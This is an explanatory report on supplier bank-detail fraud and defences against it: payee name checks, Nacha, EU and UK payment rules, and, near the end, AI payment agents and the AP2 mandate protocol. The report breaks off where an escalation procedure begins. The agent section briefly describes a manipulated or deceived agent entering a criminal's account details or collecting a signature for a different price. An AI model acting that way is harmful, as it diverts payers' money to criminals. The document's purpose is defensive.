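A callback establishes whether a supplier wants its money in a particular account. The receiving bank also knows whose account it is, but for a long time payers' banks rarely asked it. European banks routed transfers by account number alone and had no duty to check that the name the payer typed matched the account. American payments work in much the same way, so Baltimore could send a contractor's money to an account in another name before a bank noticed.

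A *payee name check* compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account before the money leaves. Britain's version is Confirmation of Payee. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) first required the six biggest banking groups to provide it, and coverage was widespread by July 2020. Over 320 organisations now offer the check and carry out more than two million a day, according to the PSR's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. The rule that requires banks to take part was due to expire on 1 November 2026, but in July the PSR's *Extending Specific Direction 17* (2026) proposed removing the expiry date.

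The EU's version is Verification of Payee. *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) has required euro-area banks to offer it free of charge since 9 October 2025 and gives banks in the other member states until 9 July 2027. The scheme had 2,768 participating banks and other payment providers by April 2026, all but 25 of them in the euro area, according to the European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026).

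### One request and its four answers

Suppose a Dutch city is about to pay a German paving firm at a new account. A clerk types the firm's name and account number into the city's online banking. Before the city's bank lets the clerk authorise the payment, it sends both details to the German bank, which compares the name with its own record and sends back an answer. This takes no more than five seconds, according to RedCompass Labs' *6 ways to future-proof for FedNow's latest update*. The city's bank shows the result to the clerk, who decides whether to pay. The check has to come first because an instant transfer in euros must reach the other account within ten seconds of the order.

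The table gives the four possible answers and a sensible response to each when a supplier has asked to change its account.

| Answer | Meaning | Response to a changed account |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The names agree | Make the usual callback, then activate the account |
| Close match | The names differ slightly, and the payer sees the account holder's name | Compare that name with the contract, make the callback, then correct the record |
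| No match | The names differ, and the payer gets a warning | Hold the change, call the supplier and ask who owns the account |
| Not possible | The banks could not make the comparison | Make the callback and repeat the check before the first payment |

PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) gives punctuation, word order and endings such as "GmbH" as examples of differences that count as a close match.

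The organisation can be less strict when the supplier has already confirmed receiving money in the account. It can pay after a match, and after a close match it can pay and correct the name. It should still hold the payment after a "no match", because either the supplier's record is wrong or something about the account has changed.

### How often names fail to match

Early results from different sources are similar. In Luxembourg, 60% of checks gave a match, 19% a close match, 14% no match and 7% no comparison, according to *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg* by ABBL, the country's bankers' association. Swan, a payment provider, reported 60% matches and 18.5% close matches for its own customers. In France, 80% of 180 million checks in the first month gave a full or partial match, according to Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee*.

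None of these sources gives the share of mismatches that were false alarms, but it must be very high. Even if one payment in 2,500 in Luxembourg were fraudulent, and all of those produced a "no match", there would be 350 "no match" answers for each fraud. Some of the others would come from mistyped account numbers, which the check is also meant to catch, but most probably involve honest payees whose bank has them under another name.

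Businesses are especially prone to name mismatches. A caterer may send invoices as Blue Door Kitchen while its account is in the name of J. Murphy Foods Ltd. *Verification of Payee*, published by the Euro Banking Association, an industry body, lists trading names, branch names and different limits on name length among the causes of problems. Banks also have no common standard for comparing names, according to the paper, so the same small difference could be a close match at one bank and a mismatch at another.

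### Effects on fraud and misdirected payments

The evidence that name checks reduce fraud is weaker than their popularity suggests. The PSR's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) reported fewer accidentally misdirected payments and "some evidence" that banks using the check were receiving less fraudulent money. Fraud was still rising at banks without it. Criminals may have moved their accounts to those banks, in which case total fraud fell by less than the figures from banks using the check imply. An earlier PSR announcement credited the check with preventing a larger rise in scams, but that claim depends on an estimate of what would have happened without it.

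Business losses to invoice and mandate scams fell 36%, from £43.6 million in 2020 to £28.0 million in 2025, according to UK Finance. Over the same period, losses rose in scams where the victim pays the intended person and gets nothing in return, such as fake investments. A name check can't stop those scams, so this pattern would be expected if the check worked. But the data begin in the year the check became widespread, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Banks also introduced other warnings and better detection.

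UK Finance reports that redirected-payment fraud fell to a record low, but it says only that Confirmation of Payee and warning messages "may help" to catch such payments. RedCompass Labs, a consultancy that sells payments advice, wrongly cites the report as finding that these measures caused the record low. Frontier Economics' official *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) doesn't settle whether they did, because it covered the UK's reimbursement rules and published fraud data, not the name check.

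It is too early to judge the European check. Banque de France (2025) predicted that it would reduce the substitution of account details. In the first half of 2025, before the check began, French losses from frauds that manipulate the payer rose 37% to €245 million (Banque de France, 2026). France's payment security observatory, OSMP (2026), reported a 3.8% rise in all payment fraud for 2025, but the check was available for less than three months of that year.

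### Whether a match can replace the call

A mismatch is still useful evidence. The PSR states that payments with a mismatched name are 25 times more likely to be fraudulent. That figure shows how well the check's result separates suspicious payments from ordinary ones, but not how much fraud the check prevents.

It also allows a rough calculation for the earlier example of 2,000 bank-detail changes a year, four of them fraudulent. Suppose 14% of the changes give no match, as in Luxembourg, and those are 25 times as likely to be fraudulent as the rest. The 280 mismatches would include about 3.2 of the frauds, and the other 1,720 changes would include 0.8. For an organisation with $80,000 at stake, a $40 call would prevent about $580 of losses on average for a mismatch, but only $23 for any other change. On these figures, the call is worth its price only when the result is "no match".

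That conclusion holds only if at least two-thirds of frauds produce a mismatch, though, and the calculation assumed four-fifths. The PSR's figure comes from payments in general, whereas criminals who target suppliers have more to gain from arranging a matching name. An organisation of this size should therefore keep calling about every change and treat a mismatch as a reason for a second call.

### Accounts opened in a similar name

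Many criminals receive stolen money through other people's accounts, and the names on those accounts will not match the supplier's. To get past the check, a criminal could register a company with a name very like the supplier's and open an account for it. If the supplier is Harwell Roads Ltd, an account belonging to Harwell Road Ltd might produce a close match, and a hurried clerk would miss the difference.

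It would be even easier for a fraudster to announce a new name along with the new account. The clerk enters both, and the receiving bank correctly reports a match, because it compares the account with whatever name the payer supplied. So the clerk should take the name from the signed contract, never from the request, and a change of name should trigger the same callback as a change of account.

The EU's rules allow a stronger check for companies. If the payer's bank offers the option, the payer can submit a tax number or another official identifier instead of a name, and the receiving bank compares it with its own records if it holds that number. Harwell Road Ltd would have a different tax number from Harwell Roads Ltd. The check also avoids false alarms from trading names, so a large organisation should ask its bank for this option. The check works only if the number, like the name, comes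 from records that predate the request.

### Ignored warnings and who bears the loss

An impostor can also prepare the payer for a mismatch by writing that the account is in the name of a parent company and that the bank may show a warning. Some honest suppliers have to write something similar, for example when they have sold their unpaid invoices to a finance company that now collects the money. The clerk can't tell these messages apart by reading them. UK Finance observes that victims of investment scams tend to ignore warnings and pay if they believe the payee is genuine, and a clerk who has corresponded with an impostor for months may well do the same.

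EU law requires banks to let the payer go ahead after a warning that the name doesn't match, so the organisation needs its own way to stop the payment. Its software can keep the account inactive until a second employee has recorded a callback that explains the mismatch.

Under the EU regulation, a bank isn't liable for sending money to the account number it was given if it carried out the check correctly and the payer ignored the warning. It also isn't liable if the check correctly reported a match with the name of a criminal's look-alike company. Separate reimbursement laws may help some victims, but Britain's rules exclude all businesses except the smallest.

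If the payer's bank fails to check the name properly and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, that bank must refund the payment without delay. If the receiving bank caused the failure, for instance by reporting a match for a completely different name, it must compensate the payer's bank. Organisations should save the result of the check and the exact name they submitted, since a claim may depend on both.

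### Payments sent in batches

Large organisations mostly send payments in files, and checking the name on every line can be a nuisance. At Luxembourg's rates, a file of 1,000 payments would produce 140 mismatches and 70 checks that the banks couldn't complete, all on payment day. EU law lets businesses opt out of the check when they submit several payments as a package, and opt back in at any time. The bank must tell businesses opting out that their money could go to an account the intended payee doesn't hold. If this happens, the payer presumably bears the loss, because the bank has met its obligations without making a check.

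Businesses that stay in may also see less than they expect. Convera's *Verification of Payee* explains that, since 15 June 2026, the payment company has automatically let payments in business files go ahead when the payee's name matches, closely matches or cannot be compared. This keeps the payment run moving, but a look-alike company that produced a close match would be paid without anyone having to read its name.

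Since the opt-out covers only packages, a practical compromise is for the organisation to opt out for the main file, which goes to accounts that suppliers have already confirmed, and send the first payment to any changed account on its own. The bank must then offer the check for that payment. Checking the name on the day the supplier asks for the change is better still. This is becoming easier, as PYMNTS's *Europe’s Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026) describes account checks moving into the treasury software that businesses use to start payments.

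### Warnings that staff learn to dismiss

Before the European check began, some people feared that alarming messages would make payers abandon their transfers. Natixis CIB found little effect on the number of transfers, although about a fifth of French checks gave neither a full nor a partial match. Most people who saw a warning presumably paid anyway, perhaps after correcting the name. Paying was nearly always the right decision, which is how clerks get into the habit of dismissing warnings.

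An organisation can break that habit by running the check once on the whole vendor master file and correcting the names that cause false alarms. If this reduced mismatches from 14% to 1%, a run of 1,000 payments would produce ten, few enough to investigate individually. Staff should correct a name only when the supplier has confirmed the account through an old contact. Otherwise, a clerk who changes the name just to clear the warning might enter the criminal's name and make every later payment look correct.

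### Payments to other countries

The British and European checks are separate systems, so a British company can't count on getting a name check result when a supplier moves its account to Spain. The European Payments Council plans a new version of its scheme for November 2027. Until June 2026 it consulted on opening the scheme to payment providers in countries outside the European Economic Area that already use its euro transfer schemes, including Britain. It also consulted on covering other currencies within the area.

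According to UK Finance, losses on scam payments sent abroad rose 40% in 2025 to £69.6 million, and the number of payments doubled to 12,312. Criminals may be favouring countries the name check doesn't cover, but these figures include every kind of scam in which the victim authorises the payment, and a 40% rise in investment scams could also explain the increase. Either way, an organisation loses a useful check when a domestic supplier asks to be paid into an account abroad, and a second callback is a reasonable replacement.

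### What American payers can check

In January 2026 the US Federal Reserve introduced a service that lets a bank compare a payee's name with an account number before sending money through any payment system. According to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Payee Name Verification*, the service initially relies on 12 months of past transactions. The Fed sells it to financial institutions, so a town has to ask whether its bank uses the service and will share the results.

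The main weakness, as RedCompass Labs points out, is that an account receiving its first payment has no history to search. This seriously limits the check for bank-detail changes, because it would give no useful answer for either a criminal's newly opened account or the new account of an honest supplier that had just changed banks. An older account would be easier to check, but the reliability of the result depends heavily on where the names in the history come from. If they include names typed by earlier payers, one successful diversion could make the next payment to the same account look legitimate.

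The Fed also plans to offer the check to banks that use FedNow, its instant-payment service, according to PYMNTS's *FedNow Readies Cross-Border and Payment Request Pilots*. FedNow's limit rose from $1 million to $10 million per payment in November 2025, partly to accommodate supplier payments, so a single mistake can now cost much more.

Some payers send a few cents first and ask the supplier to confirm the amount. A correct reply shows that the account works and that whoever replied can see its transactions, but a criminal who controls the account could also give one. The test becomes useful if the payer asks a contact it already had at the supplier. An American organisation whose bank finds no payment history for a new account should treat the result as "not possible" and keep the account inactive until it has called such a contact.

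## Payment rules on when to review, authenticate or delay

An organisation can set its own triggers for checking a supplier's new account, but the payment system may also require checks or let a bank hold the money. In the United States, each participant in the main network for batch transfers decides which payments to check. European law bases one trigger on the size of the payment and the bank's fraud record. Under British law, a bank can hold a payment for longer once it has grounds to suspect fraud.

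### The American rules on looking for fraud

Many American organisations pay wages and suppliers over the ACH network, which moves bank transfers in batches. Nacha, the association that writes the network's rules, used to require fraud screening only for debits that customers authorised online and for tiny test payments, not for ordinary transfers to suppliers.

That changed in two phases in 2026. According to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*, the first began on 20 March and covered all banks that send ACH payments, businesses and payment processors that originated at least 6 million of them in 2023, and banks that received at least 10 million that year. The second covered everyone else except consumers. It was officially due to begin on 19 June, but that was a federal holiday, so it took effect in practice on Monday 22 June. Since then, even a small town that pays its road contractor by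 ACH has had a duty to look for fraud.

The duty covers payments that nobody at the town authorised, such as those made by a criminal who has broken into its online banking. It also covers payments authorised under "false pretenses". This second category matters for supplier fraud because the town's own staff approve the diverted payment. Nacha defines false pretenses as inducing a payment by misrepresenting one's identity, one's connection with or authority to act for somebody else, or who owns the receiving account. The Baltimore impostor did all three. The definition excludes scams involving fake or poor-quality goods and services, such as when a builder takes a deposit and does shoddy work.

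Participants have a lot of freedom in how they monitor payments. Each must have procedures "reasonably intended" to identify suspect payments, suited to its role and to the risk, and must review them at least once a year. It can examine risky payments closely and exempt very safe ones, but it can't decide that it needs no monitoring. Nacha suggests that businesses control changes to the payment details of suppliers and staff. A town could therefore probably comply with a short risk assessment, a written callback procedure and a scheduled annual review of both.

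Nacha is explicit that nobody has to screen every payment, or to monitor payments before processing them.

### Is it enough to check afterwards?

There is a good case for this flexibility. Nacha's original proposal, in May 2023, would have required a "commercially reasonable" fraud "detection system". On the earlier figures, a town with 100 bank-detail changes a year would save only about $2,800 from a detector, so requiring it to buy one could easily cost more than it saved. A callback is cheaper and probably catches more. Flexibility also avoids duplicated work. A sending bank can take its customers' own checks into account when designing its procedures, if it has a clear basis for relying on them, such as a contract and some oversight.

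A check made after the payment may come too late, and Nacha accepts that monitoring before processing gives the best chance of preventing fraud. Suppose there is a 40% chance each day that the criminal empties the receiving account. A check before the payment leaves would save all the money, one made a day after it arrives would save 60% on average, and one made after three days would save 22%. The rules set no maximum gap between a payment and its review, so a participant could presumably comply by using a weekly report if its risk assessment supported that.

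The new role for receiving banks partly addresses this. When Nacha (2026) announced the first phase, it said these banks were sharing the work of monitoring for the first time, and pointed out that they know their account holders' profiles. A receiving bank might notice that a payment coded as business-to-business is going to a consumer's account, or that a large sum is arriving in an account that has been dormant for a year. It can then delay access to the money, ask the sending bank about the payment, or return it with the code for a questionable payment. These checks can work even after the payer has sent the money, but only if the receiving bank makes them before the criminal withdraws it, and Nacha doesn't require that either.

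Nacha could have required a check before the first payment to a changed account while keeping nearly all of this flexibility and adding little work. Without that requirement, a town has to make the rule itself. The town would be wise to apply it to wire transfers too, which travel over other systems and fall outside Nacha's rules. News reports say Mobile's $14.7 million was wired. If so, the duties that took effect in June did not apply to it.

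### Europe's limits based on fraud rates

European law is stricter about proving who is paying. A payer making an electronic payment must normally pass *strong customer authentication*, which requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something the payer knows (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lists the exemptions, including one that lets a bank or other payment provider skip this step for low-risk online payments up to a maximum amount that depends on the provider's fraud rate.

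| Largest payment that can skip authentication | Highest fraud rate allowed for card payments | Highest fraud rate allowed for bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent online payments over 90 days divided by the value of all online payments of the same type. Fraud counts in full even if the bank gets the money back or the customer passed authentication.

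Suppose a bank's customers send €2 billion in online transfers over 90 days, of which €160,000 is fraudulent. The fraud rate is 0.008%, which is too high for the €500 limit but low enough for €250. A customer could then send €240 to a plumber without authentication but would have to authenticate a transfer of €260. If fraud rose to €240,000, the rate would be 0.012%, which would allow a limit of only €100. Above €300,000, the bank would not qualify for the exemption at all.

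Under the European Commission's rules, if the bank's fraud rate exceeds the limit, it must immediately report the breach to its regulator and explain how it will bring the rate down. It can keep using the exemption unless the rate stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters, in which case it must stop using it for payments in that range. It can start again after one quarter back within the limit, once it has notified the regulator and supplied evidence. Auditors check the fraud figures at least once a year.

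Even with a low fraud rate, the bank must analyse each payment as it happens. It cannot use the exemption if it finds unusual spending, an unfamiliar device, malware, a known fraud pattern, an abnormal location for the payer or a high-risk location for the payee.

The limits for transfers roughly follow the expected-cost rule described earlier. Average fraud is 2.5 cents on both a €500 transfer at a fraud rate of 0.005% and a €250 transfer at 0.01%, and 1.5 cents in the last row. Larger payments therefore require a lower fraud rate. The limits also give banks a commercial reason to reduce fraud, because a bank with more fraud has to impose more extra steps, which customers dislike.

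An accounts payable department sees too few frauds to base such a trigger on its own records. Even at the bank in the example, one business customer's loss of €100,000 would raise the rate by 0.005 percentage points, which would reduce the limit from €250 to €100 if the increase persisted.

For supplier fraud, the exemption matters less than the authentication, because few invoices for roads or arenas are for less than €500. Authentication does little to stop a diverted payment, because the clerk who sends it is who they claim to be.

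### Tying an approval to the payee and the amount

The European standard's dynamic linking requirement is more useful for supplier payments. Before the payer approves an online payment, the bank must show them the amount and the payee. The approval generates a code that is valid only for that amount and payee, so changing either one invalidates the code.

For a batch, the code covers the total and the list of payees. Suppose a company approves a file of 300 payments worth €2.1 million, and malware then replaces one supplier with a criminal. The list has changed, so the code no longer works. Moving €50,000 from one listed supplier to another would change neither the total nor the list, and the regulation doesn't require the code to cover each payee's share. Banks must also protect the integrity of the amounts by other means.

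Dynamic linking can't help if the account was wrong from the start. If a clerk entered a criminal's account in the vendor master file last month, the approval is tied to that account, and the bank will make sure the money goes there.

An organisation can still copy the idea in its own software. If the manager approves only the hypothetical contractor's $80,000 invoice, a clerk can change the account the next day and the approval still stands. If the approval also covers the amount and account number, the change cancels it and the payment goes back to the manager with the new account highlighted. This adds little work, because the manager reviews the payment again only if something changes between approval and payment. It would miss an account that had changed before the invoice arrived, so the organisation would still need a separate check on the first payment to a new account.

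The standard also lets payers keep a list of trusted payees. The bank must authenticate the payer when they create or change the list, but can skip authentication for later payments to anyone on it. This follows the same principle as checking a change of bank details instead of every invoice, although the bank confirms only that its own customer changed the list.

### The exemption for corporate payment systems

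Large organisations often send payment files to the bank directly from their accounting software, with no person entering a code for each one. The European standard lets banks skip strong authentication for these systems if only businesses and other non-consumers can use them and the regulator is satisfied that they are at least as secure. The European Commission justified this by saying that many corporate systems are already highly secure.

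This exemption sets no maximum payment and no fraud rate that the bank must stay below. A draft from the European Banking Authority (2017) appears to have included a fraud limit, allowing payments of any size through corporate systems if the fraud rate stayed at or below 0.005%. The European Commission's final table has no column for this limit.

Losing a running measure of fraud on the largest payments is a drawback, but the draft limit would have given erratic results. One fraud of €14.7 million would have put a bank over the 0.005% limit unless its corporate systems processed at least €294 billion in the same period. A bank with excellent controls could therefore have failed because of one customer's mistake, and the limit could have missed poor controls that nobody had yet exploited.

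The exemption does little to change the risk of supplier fraud. A secure connection can prove that the file came from the company and that nobody altered it on the way, but the company has to rely on its own checks to establish whether the account numbers in it belong to the suppliers.

### Britain's power to delay a payment

Britain allows banks to delay some payments under a rule aimed at those the real customer has approved by mistake. The money must normally reach the payee's account by the end of the business day after the bank receives the order, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*. That leaves little time to investigate. Since 30 October 2024, a bank has been able to take longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.

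The bank has to establish those grounds by the end of the first business day after the order. FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) explains that it can then wait up to three more days, but no longer than it needs to decide whether to pay. Guidance from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA (2024), gives the total as four business days. The bank can delay the payment only if it needs the time to make enquiries with the customer or a relevant third party, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024).

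On this timetable, a bank that received an order on a Friday would have until the end of Monday to find grounds for suspicion and until the end of Thursday to decide. Mobile paid on a Friday and the first questions came the following Wednesday, so a British-style delay could have held the money just long enough, if the bank had found grounds for suspicion before sending it. Most British online transfers arrive within seconds, so in practice the bank's software has to flag a suspicious payment immediately.

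"Reasonable grounds to suspect" is a lower standard than thinking fraud is likely, but the law doesn't attach a probability to it. The bank presumably needs some fact about the particular payment, such as reports from other victims about the account. A first payment to an account would probably not be enough, since every new supplier requires one. So the bank's power to delay a payment can't replace an organisation's own waiting period, which applies to every changed account whether or not anything looks wrong.

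The bank must tell the payer about the delay, the reason for it and any information it needs, unless the law prohibits this. It is also liable for any interest and charges the payer incurs because of the delay.

The question the bank asks during a delay matters more than the length of the delay. If the bank had phoned Baltimore's accounts payable office and asked whether the payment was genuine, the staff would have said yes in good faith. A better question is whether anyone has made a callback about the new account. If nobody has, the clerk can make one while the money waits.

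Banks and regulators do not appear to have published how often banks use the power, or how many of the delayed payments are fraudulent. Without both figures, nobody outside the banks can judge whether the power stops much fraud or mainly delays legitimate payments. Losses to invoice and mandate scams fell to a record low in 2025, the first full year of the power, but other defences were also improving, so the delays may have contributed little.

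### The EU's coming duty to suspend payments

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation would require banks to suspend suspicious payments, whereas British banks may choose to delay them. According to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), the member states' governments adopted the text on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. At the start of November it still needed a second reading in the European Parliament, signature and publication. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR Final Compromise Texts Published* explains that most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so banks are unlikely to have to comply before late 2028.

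The table compares the British power with the compromise text that the Council of the European Union (2026) circulated in April.

| | Britain's delay power | EU compromise text |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank does | May delay the payment | Must suspend the payment |
| Evidence it needs | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer | Objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud |
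| Time to decide | Up to four business days | Normally until the end of the next business day, and 10 seconds for an instant transfer |
| If it has the evidence and pays anyway | The delay rules provide no refund | The payer bears no loss, unless the payer acted fraudulently |

Under the EU text, neither an unusual payment nor the result of a payee name check is by itself a sufficient reason to suspect fraud. That restriction makes sense, because suspending every mismatch in Luxembourg would stop one payment in seven. The text does not specify which combinations of warning signs would be enough. A name mismatch on a large payment to an account that already has a fraud report against it would surely qualify. Mobile's payment is a harder case, because the new account may have been the only warning sign the bank could see.

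Unlike Nacha's rules, the new text also requires the payer's bank to monitor a payment before executing it and the payee's bank to monitor it before releasing the money. The payer's bank must refund the payment if it can't show that both banks did this. The payee's bank may return the money if it has objectively justified reasons for suspicion, and must return it if the signs of fraud are "clear and incontrovertible".

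Ten seconds is too short for a person to phone anyone, so software will nearly always make the decision on instant transfers. The text removes the bank's duty to contact the payer about a suspended instant transfer, and the bank has to decide on the evidence it already has. An organisation that wants its bank to have time to ask questions should send the first payment to a changed account as an ordinary transfer.

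The existing limits on skipping authentication could change too. Under the Council of the European Union's text, an approval would still be linked to the payee and the amount, but the European Banking Authority would draft new exemptions within a year of the regulation entering into force. The exemptions can depend on the level of fraud risk, the amount, how often the payment recurs, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer. They could therefore keep the present table, change its figures or treat business payments separately.

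### Which businesses get their money back

Britain introduced its delay power to support another rule, which since 7 October 2024 has required banks to reimburse many victims who were tricked into making a payment. The reimbursement rule covers consumers, charities with an annual income below £1 million, and businesses with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets. It doesn't cover large companies or cities, although they make some of the biggest supplier payments.

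The sending and receiving banks normally split the cost of reimbursement equally, up to a maximum that the regulator set at £85,000 when the scheme began. A check is therefore worth more to a bank when the customer is entitled to reimbursement. Suppose each builder is about to send £60,000 to a criminal, and that a review costs the sending bank £30 and catches 90% of frauds. The bank would bear £30,000 of the smaller builder's loss, so a review is worth its cost when the probability of fraud exceeds about 0.11%. The bank would owe the larger builder nothing, so reimbursement alone would not justify the review at any probability of fraud.

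Banks have other reasons to prevent fraud, including their reputation, the risk of losing a customer and money laundering laws. But the maximum weakens the financial incentive even for customers who are covered. If the smaller builder sends £500,000, the sending bank's share is only £42,500, less than a tenth of the payment.

In the United States, Nacha's rules do not change who is liable for losses. They state that they do not alter the commercial law governing these transfers, and they create duties only to Nacha, which can enforce its rules against participants. A town that loses money because its bank monitored payments badly therefore gets no new claim against the bank. Thousands of banks probably accepted the rules partly because of this limit.

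The EU text gives banks a much stronger incentive to suspend suspicious payments. If a bank has good reason to suspect a €60,000 payment and lets it through, it could have to cover the full amount. At a 2% probability of fraud, the average loss is €1,200, so a bank would be tempted to suspend the payment even though 98 in 100 like it are honest. The main limit on this incentive is that a bank without good reason for suspicion must execute an authorised payment that meets the terms of the customer's contract.

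These protections refer to the payer and are not expressly limited to consumers, but businesses should not count on them yet. EU payment law has long let banks and their business customers agree to drop some of the liability rules, so a finance director should ask whether the company's contract with its bank drops any. A separate right to a refund applies when criminals pose as the victim's bank rather than as a supplier, and Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR Final Compromise Texts Published* explains that only consumers have this right.

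There is a reasonable argument for leaving businesses with part of the loss. Only the payer has the supplier's old phone number, so it can make a $40 call that the bank can't. If the bank always covered the loss, a busy department would have less reason to make that call. But the payer can't see that the receiving account is three weeks old or that other victims have reported it. This suggests sharing the loss according to who skipped a check they could have made. The EU's penalties for failing to monitor and the British split of losses between banks both do this to some extent. But neither depends on whether a larger business made its callback, which is usually the most important question in supplier fraud.

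### AI and data-protection law

The EU AI Act doesn't require a bank to have a person review each fraud alert. The Act's heaviest duties, including human oversight, apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. That class includes software that assesses a person's creditworthiness, with an exception for software that detects financial fraud. A bank that reused its fraud score to decide whether to lend to a sole trader probably couldn't rely on the exception.

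Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people have a right not to be subject to a decision made entirely by software if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance where the decision is necessary for a contract or authorised by another law, but they come with safeguards. A bank that relies on the contract exception, for example, must let the customer have a person review the case. The right applies only to individuals, so a limited company can't invoke it when software delays payment of its invoice. A self-employed translator might be able to if her bank's software blocked her account for a month, but a one-day hold on a single payment is probably too minor.

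The new EU payments text limits the payer's bank to data on the customer's payment history, the payment itself, the device and IP address used, and the payee. The bank may keep these data for up to five years after the customer leaves. The list does not obviously include the customer's emails, which often contain the clearest evidence of supplier fraud. Only the payer can easily check whether the request to use a new account came from an email address that nobody had seen before May.

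Banks will also have to share data with each other when they have objectively justified reasons to suspect a user of fraud. This could make rescues like the one in Oregon, where an earlier victim's case had exposed the receiving account, depend less on luck. Because shared warnings can be wrong, the EU text requires a bank that receives one to make its own assessment before closing the customer's account.

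## Payment assistants designed to stop and ask

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools, such as sending a payment. In accounts payable, an agent could read suppliers' emails, match their invoices to orders and prepare the payment file. It could also act on a forged request and enter the criminal's bank details faster than a clerk could. Developers usually address this risk by making the agent stop and ask a person, but two published payment systems stop for different reasons.

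### A bank assistant that asks before every transfer

*Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes Ryt AI, the assistant of a licensed digital bank in Malaysia. A customer types a request or uploads a picture of a bill. The language model extracts the recipient's name, the bank, the account number (or another identifier such as a phone number), the amount and the reference. Fixed rules then check that the details make sense, for example that the amount is above zero, and the assistant asks about anything missing or ambiguous. The bank's payment system checks the balance, transfer limits and money laundering rules. Finally, the customer sees a summary and must choose Approve, Decline or Edit before any money moves.

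Every transfer triggers this pause, and the customer always answers it. Larger transfers also require two-factor authentication, such as a password and a fingerprint. Malaysian regulations set the threshold, which applies when a transfer to another person, or the customer's total for the day, exceeds RM250 (roughly US$60). Counting the daily total stops a criminal from avoiding the check by asking for several small transfers. Payments to merchants aren't totalled this way, so a customer deceived by a fake shop could make several payments of RM240 and confirm each only once.

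The assistant had more than 50,000 users and handled about 80,000 transactions a month. Chua, Tan and colleagues tested five language models on 2,000 conversations and compared their accuracy, speed, cost, safety and command of language. In live use, the assistant made things up in fewer than 1.5% of cases, mostly when answering general questions. The bank tolerates up to 0.5% in payments. If all 80,000 monthly transactions were payments and errors reached that limit, the fixed rules or the customer would have to catch a wrong detail in 400 payments a month. The paper doesn't report how often customers chose Decline or Edit, which would help show whether they read the summary.

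The confirmation can catch a misread amount or the wrong recipient. It offers little protection against supplier fraud, because the criminal has deceived the person answering. If the customer uploads an invoice with forged bank details, the assistant can extract all five correctly, and the summary will match what the customer expects.

### A workflow that pauses for missing details

*A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a research system for card payments developed at Singapore Management University and Mastercard. One agent receives the request and passes it through two others to the right workflow, which registers a card, retrieves a saved card or makes a payment. Ordinary functions carry out the steps in each workflow. When a workflow needs information only the user can supply, such as a card number, an interrupt pauses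 it until the user replies.

Code then checks the reply. A card number must pass the Luhn check, a calculation on its digits that catches most typing mistakes. The workflow resumes if the number passes; otherwise it stops and an agent reports the failure. The program stores the number in a state variable, a named place in its memory. Later steps read it from there instead of from text the language model has written, so the model can't change a digit between entry and payment.

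The paper concludes that critical information "can never be tampered or hallucinated". At most, this is true after the program has stored the information. The program would store a criminal's account number as accurately as a supplier's, and a check for typing mistakes can't distinguish between them.

The researchers tested the system on 1,000 requests, 250 for each workflow and 250 irrelevant ones, such as a request for a joke. They simulated the payment functions, included no category of fraudulent requests, and left security guardrails to future work. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, succeeded on at least 99.6% of requests in every group. The smallest Llama model completed at most 10.4% of any group of payment-related requests but scored 100% on the irrelevant ones, because it rarely started a workflow. A perfect score for stopping is therefore weak evidence of good judgment unless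 the system also completes legitimate requests.

### Signed mandates and absent users

In both systems, the user is there to answer. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 as a common way for agents to prove they have permission to buy something. It later donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for its passwordless sign-in standards. According to PPC Land, version 0.2 came out on 28 April 2026 and added payments made while the user is absent.

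Permission is given as a *mandate*, a digitally signed document that becomes invalid if anyone alters it. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and a payment mandate covers how they will pay. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, calls mandates a "durable record of consent".

If the user is present, the agent assembles an order and the shop signs it. The user then sees the order on a screen and signs mandates tied to it. European law similarly ties an approval to the payee and the amount. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids a language model from running that screen because it treats the agent as a potential attacker. A manipulated agent could show one price and collect a signature for another. The shop and the payment companies must also check the mandates with ordinary code.

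If the user will be absent, they sign a mandate in advance that sets conditions for the purchase. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The mandate stays open while the agent looks for tickets. When the agent finds some, it signs a closed mandate for that order with its own key, and the shop and payment companies check the order against the user's conditions. If they can't determine whether a condition is met, the shop or the provider of the payment credentials can return an error and bring the user back to approve the order directly.

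An absent user therefore approves a rule instead of a payment. Code can easily check a price limit or a list of approved shops, but a condition like "close to the main stage" is harder to check, and code can't enforce a condition the user forgot to include. The protocol recommends that such mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which limits the harm from a badly written one.

A town could use the same idea to let its agent pay the road contractor up to $100,000 a month, into the account on file, until the contract ends. A new account would fall outside the mandate, so the agent would have no authority to pay it, however convincing the email was. The protocol would need some changes, because it was designed for shopping and its documentation still lists real-time bank transfers as a future addition.

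A mandate can't help if a deceived clerk has already accepted the criminal's account, and neither can the European link between approval and payee. In a dispute, the signed mandate would then show that the town had authorised the payment.

### Escalating a change of bank details

Suppose an agent reads an email asking the town to pay the contractor's $80,000 invoice into a new account. The town could handle the request in this order.

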